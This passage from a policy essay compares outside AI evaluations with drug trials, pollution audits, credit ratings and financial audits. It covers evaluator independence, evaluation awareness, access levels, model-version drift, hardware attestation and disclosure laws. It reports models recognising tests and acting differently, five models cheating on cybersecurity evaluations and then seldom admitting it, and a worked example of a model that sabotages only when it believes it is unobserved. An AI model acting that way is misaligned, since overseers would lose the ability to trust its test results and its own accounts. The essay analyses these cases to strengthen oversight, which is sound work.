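Some of the remaining distortion was subtle. One article combined two failed trials of the drug desvenlafaxine and changed how it handled data from patients who had dropped out, which made the combined result statistically significant. The article did report the two separate failures, starting on the fifth page of the results.

In the years between the two groups of drugs, leading journals began to require authors to register trials in advance, and a 2007 law required companies to register many trials and report the results publicly. Turner and colleagues think such changes played a major part in the improvement, though lawsuits and bad publicity may have been enough to cause it. The government has enforced the law weakly, leaving more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

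Registration would be useful for AI evaluations too. When a system card reports five outside tests, readers can't tell whether the developer commissioned five or nine. If evaluators registered each test before running it, with the model version and the score that would worry them, readers could see which results were missing. Exploratory work is harder to register. For example, METR couldn't have announced in advance how GPT-5.6 Sol would cheat. But a registry could let evaluators add unexpected findings as long as they labelled them as unplanned.

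But complete reporting would protect readers less in AI than in medicine. A sloppy test for a dangerous ability tends to miss a real danger and make the developer's model look safer, while a sloppy drug trial tends to hurt the company by missing a real benefit. A developer could therefore publish every test it had registered and still give false reassurance if the tests were weak.

### Pollution auditors who no longer answered to their clients

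Drug companies sponsored the trials behind every account a doctor might read, so the antidepressant studies can't show what happens when someone else chooses and pays the evaluator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on that question in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons each year and reports to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could ban dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

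In practice, plants could shop for a lenient auditor. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under a new system with four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
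- the auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool
- engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, often just below it. They were 80% less likely to do so under the new system.

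The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. The average reduction also depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

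Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest firms. By the same logic, an AI evaluator's good reputation doesn't fully settle questions about who chose and paid it.

Auditors in both groups filed the same kind of report with the same regulator, so placement and format can't explain the difference. But the researchers introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is weaker, non-randomised evidence that the bonus helped.

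Duflo and colleagues also think the parts depended on one another. Paying auditors from a central pool would do little if plants could still choose lenient ones. Without repeat measurements, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report.

The failure of Gujarat's old audit system may be as instructive for AI as the success of the new one. Certification and compulsory rotation are often proposed for AI auditors. Gujarat already had both, but they didn't produce honest reports while the plants chose and paid the auditors.

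The experiment applies less well to AI evaluations in other respects. Experts may disagree for good reasons about whether a model could sabotage its developer, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney ten days apart should get similar numbers. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, far more than the number of organisations that can test a model's knowledge of virology. And the law required the plants to submit audits, but an AI developer can often decline an evaluation.

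Some of Gujarat's auditors seem to have invented results, but there is no sign that AI evaluators do. AI evaluators are more likely to show a milder bias, such as leaving out an unflattering claim to protect a relationship, as METR admitted to doing in its Frontier Risk Report. Repeating the tests wouldn't reveal that kind of omission.

### Credit ratings and the price of access

Credit ratings are closer to AI evaluations in this respect, since they depend on expert judgement. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the grades, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

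*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did, and while only Moody's charged them, it gave the higher ratings. After S&P switched, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category and caught up with Moody's. They rose only for bonds with a greater potential conflict of interest, such as those likely to bring S&P higher fees.

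Agencies paid by issuers may have given higher ratings to please their clients or because they were better informed. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues for the second explanation, since a company may share more private information with an agency it has a contract with. Their more optimistic ratings predicted higher profits later, and they became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors.

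More recent evidence doesn't favour either way of paying. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compares three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate.

Investors aren't neutral either, since some have bet that a bond will rise and others that it will fall. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) recounts that the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones in January 2013 for, among other things, falsely stating that it didn't know which side its subscribers were on. An AI evaluator working for a developer's rival would face similar pressure to find fault, while one working for a customer that had already built products on the model might face pressure to find no problems.

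Using two evaluators paid by different parties may work better than looking for a payer with no stake in the result. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, found that ratings from S&P, which is paid by the companies it rates, responded more to a company's credit risk after Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, began covering that company. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* found that managers also disclosed more bad news themselves once Egan-Jones covered their company, especially where the other agencies tended to inflate ratings. Neither study was a randomised trial, so other differences between the companies may explain part of these results.

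Like Bonsall, AI developers say that outsiders learn more by cooperating. But METR saw unreleased models and internal records at Anthropic without charging a fee. An evaluator can have the close relationship that such access requires without being paid by the developer.

Credit ratings are easier to check against outcomes than most AI evaluations. If an agency calls 1,000 bonds safe and 80 of them default, everyone can see that it was too generous. A claim that the risk of catastrophe is very low may never be tested this way, so a lenient AI evaluator could keep a good reputation for much longer.

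### Whether longer auditors' reports tell readers anything new

People who want a formal opinion on AI safety claims also have to decide how much the auditor should explain. Many countries now require auditors to describe the hardest parts of an audit, as the PCAOB does in its rules on critical audit matters. Britain was one of the first to adopt such a requirement, in 2013.

*Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2018) compared large companies that got the longer reports with companies that kept the old format, over the two years before and after the change. It found no evidence that the longer reports significantly changed how investors reacted, as measured by share prices and trading around the day of publication.

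Minutti-Meza (2021), a co-author of that study, later reviewed research from several countries in *The art of conversation* and concluded that studies of real companies don't consistently show that the longer reports give investors new information or improve audits. One reason is that investors had usually heard the information already. One team searched British companies' earlier announcements and found that the companies had already disclosed the vast majority of the risks the auditors described. Exceptions include a study in which lenders offered British companies easier terms after the change.

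Share prices are an insensitive measure of whether investors use these disclosures, because a large company's annual report seldom moves prices anyway. The PCAOB's *Further Evidence on the Initial Impact of Critical Audit Matter Requirements* (2022) found that investors on average showed no response to the American version. Yet 80% of the investors who read the disclosures said they used them to identify risks. *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters*, by Burke, Hoitash and colleagues, found limited evidence that share prices fell when an auditor raised an unexpected matter, so investors may respond only when a disclosure surprises them.

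Auditors have little incentive to report anything unexpected. Minutti-Meza points out that they earn nothing extra for being forthcoming and risk a dispute with the client or a lawsuit. KPMG, the auditor of the British construction contractor Carillion, listed contract revenue and the value of past acquisitions among the key matters in its 2016 report. Alleged irregularities later emerged in both areas, and the company collapsed. Minutti-Meza doubts that KPMG's wording would have made investors look more closely.

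Describing a problem may make an auditor less likely to insist on fixing it. In one experiment, participants proposed smaller corrections to a doubtful estimate when the audit report listed it as a key matter, perhaps because they felt disclosure was enough. An AI evaluator might similarly mention a weakness in a footnote and not press the developer to correct its claim.

AI auditors could easily start using stock phrases too. "Models may behave differently when they suspect a test" is true of most recent models, so readers learn little from it. They would learn more from "The model suspected a test in half the biology samples, and we couldn't tell whether it was holding back."

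The disappointing results for company accounts are not a reason for AI evaluators to write less. Investors already have the accounts, analysts' notes and calls with management, whereas the public has few other sources on an AI model. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol contained three estimates that weren't in the system card, and few auditors' reports add that much to a company's accounts.

### Who pays AI evaluators

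METR takes no fee for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Heavy use of the best models is expensive, so a company could hurt METR by withdrawing this support.

Other evaluators work as paid contractors. OpenAI's payments don't depend on the findings, but OpenAI also decides whom to invite next time, so a tester that depends on these contracts has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Some testers decline payment, but readers can't tell from that alone which of the organisations named in a system card were paid for their work on that model.

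Evaluators can have ties to AI companies other than fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn that evaluators may hold shares in an AI company, especially if they used to work there and can't yet sell. Others may hope for a job at a company they are assessing. Donations avoid some of these problems, but Koivula and Tlaie consider them too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

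| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What could still bias the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's risk assessments | METR and the developer, by agreement | METR's funders, while developers supply free use of models | Fear of losing access |
| OpenAI's outside testers | OpenAI | OpenAI, unless the tester declines | Hope of another contract |
| Government institutes | The government, though tests before release need the developer's cooperation | Taxpayers | Political pressure, or fear of losing early access |
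| A pooled fund, as Koivula and Tlaie propose | The fund | Developers jointly, perhaps with donors | Developers' influence over the fund |
| A system like Gujarat's | Chance | A central pool | Favours from the developer, unless someone repeats the tests |

### Pooled money, assigned evaluators and repeated tests

Koivula and Tlaie want the leading AI companies to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which would have been about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the initial money, and an independent non-profit would run the fund.

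The sums look adequate, since even a $10 million contribution could pay for several AAL-2 audits at $1 million or more each. Keeping the fund independent would be harder. If developers could stop paying after a harsh report, every evaluator the fund supported would have a reason to be lenient. Developers could reduce that risk by committing several years' money in advance.

Koivula and Tlaie draw on the example of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect and insure boilers. The comparison is limited because a boiler's owner loses a good deal when it explodes, whereas an AI developer might bear only a small part of the harm from its model. Koivula and Tlaie accept that AI companies would have a similar motive only under stronger liability laws.

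A fund also wouldn't control how much access evaluators get. A developer could give the fund's evaluator one week and few documents, while giving an evaluator it preferred three months and its internal records. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement, partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. If those terms set a minimum period and a list of documents, it would be harder for developers to favour one evaluator over another.

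Random assignment would be difficult with so few evaluators, and developers would object to sharing secrets with an organisation they hadn't chosen. A fund might instead keep a list of four qualified biology evaluators, let the developer reject one for a stated security reason, and pick at random from the other three. The developer would lose most of its power to choose a friendly evaluator but could still exclude one that had leaked documents.

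Koivula and Tlaie also propose rotating evaluators after a set period. Rotation limits how close an evaluator and a developer can become, but it loses the knowledge the evaluator has built up. METR changed its mind several times during its 11 weeks at Anthropic as it learned more, and a new evaluator would have to start again. Gujarat's rotation rule didn't stop false reports, so rotation seems a poor substitute for changing who chooses and pays the evaluator.

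Repeating some of the tests is probably the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. If an evaluator ran 50 tests before a release, a government institute could pick ten at random, rerun them on the same checkpoint and publish both sets of scores. The first evaluator wouldn't know in advance which ten. Brundage and colleagues recommend more broadly that companies, donors, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of how good the auditors are.

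Repeating the tests would expose careless work and wrong scores, but not a poor choice of tests or a generous reading of the results. To catch those problems, a second evaluator with a different funder could study the same evidence and write down its conclusion before seeing the first evaluator's. The developer would have to give both evaluators access, but this could start before a fund is set up.

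## Whether the evidence can support an opinion, and on which version of a model

An auditor needs enough evidence as well as independence, and the evidence has to be about something that stays the same. Two evaluators with different funders could both wrongly conclude that nothing is wrong with a model because it behaved better in their tests than it does in use. A cement company's emissions for last year are fixed, but an AI developer may still be training a model while outsiders test it.

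### Apollo's decision on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, less than two weeks before Anthropic released the model. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo decided it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without new experiments, which would take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic's system card includes a summary that Apollo co-wrote and endorsed. It ends with a warning that the testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

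This closely resembles a disclaimer, which auditors issue when they lack the evidence for an opinion. Apollo's doubt applied to everything it had seen, so a qualified opinion with an exception for one scenario wouldn't have covered it.

Unlike Apollo, an auditor would have left out the completed tests. Apollo mentioned that it had found nothing egregious, though it warned readers in its last sentence not to take comfort from that. An auditor would also have asked who caused the shortage of evidence. If Anthropic's release date ruled out the necessary experiments, the client imposed the restriction. Apollo doesn't mention in the summary whether it asked for more time.

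A disclaimer would generally stop a listed American company from filing its accounts, but Anthropic released Opus 4.6 based on other evidence, mostly from its own tests. That may have been reasonable, but a disclaimer that has no consequences for the developer gives it little reason to allow more time for evaluating the next model.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Opus 4.6 for three working days and reported seeing no attempts to sabotage safety research. Mentions of being evaluated appeared in 2.3% of the model's interactions, compared with 11.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, which looks like an improvement.

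But the institute also asked the models directly to identify tests. When shown two conversations, Opus 4.6 picked out the test 80% of the time and Opus 4.5 72%. When shown a single test conversation, Opus 4.6 recognised it in 45.5% of cases and Opus 4.5 in 12.5%. So the newer model was better at spotting tests but, in the institute's scenarios, mentioned them less. Anthropic drew much the same conclusion from its own investigations.

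Apollo declined to assess the model, while the institute published its results and warned that evaluation awareness complicated them. Both choices are defensible. Auditors would need agreed criteria for how much awareness invalidates a test, and none exist. A limit on how often the model mentions a test would be easy to apply, but it would favour models that detect tests without mentioning them.

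### What evaluation awareness does to a result

Later models show signs of evaluation awareness even more often. In December 2026 the UK's AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its tests of unreleased models. In one of those tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI also saw more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

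A model that considers whether it is being tested may not have concluded that it is, and may not act differently if it has. But if awareness does change its behaviour, test results could be very misleading. Suppose a model would sabotage its developer on 1% of real occasions but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 96% of tests. In 1,000 test runs, it would fail to recognise about 40 and attempt sabotage 0.4 times on average, so the evaluator would have about a 67% chance of seeing no attempts. The standard calculation for zero cases in 1,000 runs would then give 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.3%, when it is actually 1%, and running more tests would only increase the evaluator's confidence in a wrong estimate.

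Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In a study published in November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared six models' scores on a test of respecting warnings with their behaviour in similar real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Mentions of being tested appeared in 57% to 84% of test runs and 5% to 23% of real cases, depending on the model.

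The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their materials. That makes sense, because a model that mistakes a warning for an attacker's trick will think it should ignore the warning.

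OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that, across six models, those that scored better in the test tended to behave better in real use. Six models are a small sample, and the researchers matched tests to real cases only approximately. If the pattern holds more widely, an auditor could more safely attest to a comparison, such as that one model respects warnings more often than another, than to an absolute rate, such as that a model respects them at least 90% of the time.

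An auditor can accept a biased measurement if the direction and rough size of the bias are known, but for Mythos 5.2 they aren't. When Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during its automated alignment audit, it found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, or by how much.

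One way to find out is to suppress the model's internal representations of being tested, run the audit again and compare the results. Anthropic tried this on Opus 4.6. An outside evaluator would need access to the model's internals to do the same. Apollo Research (2026) has argued that evaluation awareness is a reason to give evaluators deeper access.

A claim about risk can sometimes hold despite weak alignment tests if it has other support. In its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment. METR (2026) reviewed this claim, among others, and its main concern about the assessment was evaluation awareness, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low. Anthropic had also argued that the model wasn't good enough at hidden reasoning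 and long-term planning to do ambitious harm under the company's monitoring, and that argument doesn't depend on the model's good intentions.

This fallback is getting weaker. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are eroding, some faster than the researchers had expected. An auditor who accepted Anthropic's argument for Opus 4.6 would have to check it again for each new model.

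### How much evaluators see, and for how long

Outside evaluators could do better work with more access, but they and developers have had no common way to describe the access evaluators get. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels for the access a developer gives an evaluator. These are separate from the AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

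| Access level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Prompts and answers, the chain of thought, several checkpoints, a version without safety training, and filters the evaluator can switch off | Topics in the training data, the developer's statements about its own test results, and details of its safeguards | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
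| AL2, "grey-box" | Also the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, and the ability to train it further on the evaluator's data | Also detailed descriptions of the developer's test methods, and the model's settings in use | At least 20 business days | A large jump in ability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Also the model's full internal activity, and further training towards any goal the evaluator sets | Also a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and test transcripts | More than 20 business days | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

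Suppressing a model's awareness of tests would require AL3 access. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried AL3 access on a model with private weights. Charnock and colleagues think developers can clearly provide AL2 access, because they can do so through a controlled connection without handing over the weights.

Many evaluators don't get even the time AL1 requires. METR had half that time with Opus 5.5, and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

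Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests, but they struggle to design new ones, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. Apollo needed new experiments for Opus 4.6, so a short window was especially limiting. Extra access doesn't make up for a lack of time. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators typically need more time to use additional forms of access, so three days with a model's internal activity might yield very little.

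### Matching the test to the claim

More time won't help if the test can't support the claim. In its May 2026 guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI separates three kinds of claim that call for different tests:

- To show what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably build, including good tools and a generous budget.
- To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and choose the software around the models in advance.
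- To test safeguards, they should mount the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could credibly manage within a stated budget.

An auditor could easily attest to more than a test supports. Suppose two models score 40% and 55% on hacking problems with the same basic tools. The auditor could attest that the second did better under those conditions. But the test wouldn't support a developer's claim that the first model can't solve more than half the problems, because better tools might raise its score to 60%.

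OpenAI also wants evaluators to explain how they looked for problems that can distort a score. A model may exploit a shortcut, refuse to answer, have seen the questions in training, or deliberately do badly. Some tasks are broken, with missing files or wrong answer keys. If scores are still rising at the largest budget the evaluator tried, OpenAI wants the evaluator to describe the result as a lower bound.

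The UK institute put five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or probing the test software. When the models were asked about it, their answers acknowledged wrongdoing less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). A model's account of its own conduct is therefore much weaker evidence than a written confirmation from a company's managers, who can face penalties for lying.

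In tests of ability, a success also proves more than a failure. The UK institute spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and that the institute stressed that its results show the least a model can do. An auditor could confidently give an adverse opinion on a claim that Astra can't break into such networks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but an auditor could attest only that it failed with those tools and that budget.

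OpenAI's guidance is sensible, but the company says in a footnote that it doesn't try to settle how outsiders should evaluate misalignment. The guidance is therefore most useful for narrow claims about abilities and safeguards, where an opinion is already fairly realistic, and less useful for the problem that stopped Apollo.

### The version an evaluator tested

Longer test windows can create a different problem, because a developer may change a model considerably in the 20 business days before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that the version evaluators test may be too different from the one the public gets.

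The UK institute tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, then the final one, and found that the final version's hacking abilities were substantially greater. An opinion based on the first tests, though accurate about the early version, would have understated the danger of the final model.

The evaluated version can also be stronger than the released one. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it gave METR an early version that was better at AI research than the released model. If METR found that the stronger version fell short of some threshold, the weaker one presumably would too.

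That reasoning works for only one ability at a time. While training Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that some checkpoints did better on tests related to weapons of mass destruction and others on hacking or working unaided. It used the best score from any checkpoint to assess dangerous abilities. This is a cautious way to check whether a model falls below a threshold, though the combined scores may not describe any single version. The method wouldn't work as well for honesty or willingness to sabotage, since a later round of training could make a model more deceptive without raising its scores on other tests.

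The UK institute handled this well for Opus 4.6 by testing an early snapshot and later confirming that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model. Evaluators could make this check routine by repeating a small part of each test on the released version. A large difference in results would mean that the earlier ones no longer applied.

An opinion also has to specify the system around the model's weights, including its safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards, so a test of the model's knowledge of viruses could apply to both, but each would need its own test of whether it refuses to share that knowledge. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the public version's protections against cyberattacks, so its results show what the model could do if someone got past those protections, but not how hard it would be to get past them.

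Sometimes a developer releases a new version of a model without giving it to an evaluator that tested earlier versions. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Other outside evaluators, including METR, did test it. But a customer who remembered the institute's work on earlier Claude models might wrongly assume that the institute had tested this one too.

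### Dating an opinion and deciding when it ends

Auditors have detailed rules for changes around the time they sign. Under American standards, they can't date a report earlier than the day they have gathered enough evidence. If the accounts end on 31 December and the report is dated 20 February, auditors have to look for important events in between.

They treat those events in two ways. Suppose a customer that owes the company $3 million goes bankrupt in February after a long decline. The debt was already doubtful on 31 December, so the company has to correct the accounts. If a fire destroys a factory in February, the December figures don't change because they were right at the time, but the company may have to tell readers about the fire. If the auditor learns of just one such event after finishing the rest of the work, the report can carry a second, later date for that event alone.

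After issuing a report, an auditor may learn of a fact that existed on the report date and would have affected the opinion. The auditor must then find out whether people are still relying on the report. If they are, the company should correct the accounts and tell them. If the company refuses, the auditor must take steps to warn people, including regulators, to stop relying on the report.

AI evaluations have close parallels. A month after publishing the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic improved its method for detecting cheating and found three more cases in BrowseComp, a test of web research. It lowered the model's score from 83.97% to 83.73% and recorded the change in the card. Like the doubtful debt, the mistake already existed at the time of publication. Its effect was trivial, but the same rule would apply if an evaluator discovered that half of a model's passes on a safety test came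 from cheating.

If a company connects its model to customers' bank accounts in March, a February opinion on the model without that connection is still correct, but readers need to know that it doesn't cover the connected model.

A newly discovered way past a model's safeguards is harder to classify, because the weakness existed on the report date but nobody knew about it. An opinion that the model resisted a specified set of 500 attacks would still be true, but an auditor who had attested that the safeguards were adequate would have to reconsider the opinion and perhaps withdraw it, which is another reason to prefer narrow claims.

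Accounts for a past year don't need an expiry date, but people read an opinion on an AI model to decide whether to use it now. The auditor could therefore state in advance what would end the opinion:

- the developer changes the weights or the safeguards, apart from minor changes of an agreed kind
- the developer gives the model new tools or permissions
- someone finds a method that greatly improves the model's results on the same tests
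- a fixed period passes

How long an opinion should remain valid depends on its subject. After GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised treating any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. An opinion on hacking risk might reasonably last three to six months. An opinion on whether a company followed its release procedure for a particular model wouldn't need to expire.

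Someone would have to judge which changes are minor. AI developers could follow the example of Common Criteria certificates, with an AL1 evaluation for small updates and a fuller one for large changes. A developer can alter a model on its own servers without anyone outside noticing, so either the contract would have to require the developer to tell the auditor about changes, or the auditor would need some way to check for them.

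### Tying a result to exact weights with hardware attestation

Hardware attestation is one possible way to check. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called an enclave, that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The processor can then sign a statement of which program ran. This kind of attestation doesn't require an auditor's opinion.

A test might work like this:

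1. The developer computes a hash of the model's weights. A hash is a short code that acts as a fingerprint, because changing even one number in the weights gives a completely different code. The evaluator does the same for the test program and the questions.
2. Both sides record the hashes before the test, so neither can swap files afterwards.
3. The chip starts the test program in an enclave, computes the program's hash itself, and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
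4. The developer and the evaluator check the signature and the hash. If they match the agreed program, the developer sends the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. Only the enclave can decrypt them, so the evaluator never sees the weights and the developer never sees the questions.
5. The program checks the weights and questions against the recorded hashes, runs the test and calculates the score.
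6. The enclave produces a signed record containing the score and all the hashes. Anyone can check the signature using the manufacturer's public certificate.

The record shows what score a particular set of weights got on a particular test. To connect that score to the released model, the developer would also have to run its public service in enclaves that report the hash of the weights they are using. Customers could then compare that hash with the one in the record. Including the filters and settings in the enclaves could have helped with GPT-5.5, whose final safeguards the UK institute couldn't verify.

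Researchers have built prototypes. In 2025 Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues presented Attestable Audits, which ran common benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 inside an enclave. Recent AI chips can also work in this protected mode, and in early measurements on Nvidia's H100 chips, it slowed typical language-model queries by only a few per cent. The practical work is a bigger burden than the slowdown, because both sides have to agree on the program, manage the keys and spread a large model across many protected chips. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time.

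A zero-knowledge proof serves a similar purpose without a trusted chip. The developer proves mathematically that a model whose weights have a given hash produced certain outputs, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. In 2024 South and colleagues used such proofs to verify models' benchmark results, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues extended them to training, though only for fairly simple image classifiers and recommendation systems.

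These proofs are slow to produce. A 2024 system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Proving the 5,000 answers in the refusal example at 15 minutes each would take about 52 days on one machine. Proofs for long agent tasks, in which a model takes hundreds of steps and uses outside tools, would take far longer. Charnock and colleagues expect that both enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs must become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale.

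Enclaves are also less secure when they are meant to constrain the machine's owner. In October 2025 researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract the secret keys that Intel's chips use for attestation. A developer that runs its own data centre has that access, so an auditor who suspected fraud would want the tests to run on machines the developer doesn't control.

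Even a perfect signature would leave most of the earlier problems unsolved. It can't show that the questions measure anything important, that the evaluator got the model's best performance, or that the model didn't recognise the test. It also can't rule out that the developer ran the same test on 20 checkpoints and published the best score, unless someone keeps a record of every run.

A hash also can't show whether a change matters. If a developer compresses the weights to save memory, the hash changes even if the model behaves almost identically. The auditor would know the model had changed, but would have to repeat some of the tests to find out whether the opinion still applied.

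Developers could now, with almost no effort, give each evaluator the hash of the checkpoint it tested and print the hash of the released weights in the system card. Without enclaves, outsiders would have to trust that the hashes were genuine. But if the hashes matched, the developer would have explicitly claimed that the two versions were the same, and an inspector with access to its servers could later check that claim.

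## What laws and codes require to be attached, published or filed

Most of what outside evaluators have published so far was possible because a developer agreed to it or the model's weights were free to download. Lawmakers have begun to make some outside scrutiny compulsory. California and New York require large developers to disclose how much outsiders were involved. Companies that follow the European Union's code of practice must pass evaluators' reports to a regulator, and from 2028 Illinois will require a signed audit.

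### A mention in California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, places its fuller disclosure duties on companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model. According to DLA Piper (2025), the report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". ZwillGen says a system card can fulfil the duty to publish this report.

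This is a weak requirement. The sentence "Two outside organisations tested the model for biological risks" would probably satisfy it. The developer doesn't have to name the evaluators, say how long they had, or link to anything they wrote. If their tests were part of the company's own risk assessment, the results might have to appear in the summary, which the developer would still write. OpenAI's passage on METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol has omissions, but it gives readers much more than the law seems to require.

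An earlier, stronger version of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), included an audit requirement that is not in the final law. From 2030, large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they had substantially complied with their own safety protocols. The auditor would have sent the state's attorney general a summary that "fairly presents, in all material respects" the outcome, wording close to that of an accountant's opinion. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee chose 2030 to give the young AI audit industry time to grow.

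The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that, without outside verification, the state risks enforcing the law only in egregious cases. That seems right for the transparency reports, because an official who sees only the developer's summary can notice a missing section but can't tell when a favourable sentence leaves out the worst result.

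New York followed a similar path. The RAISE Act as introduced would have required third-party audits, but legislators dropped the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' transparency report requirements as identical, including the clause on third-party evaluators. The law also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee it.

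### When the EU code requires outside evaluators

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose harms could spread widely. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way for those companies to show that they comply, though following it isn't conclusive proof.

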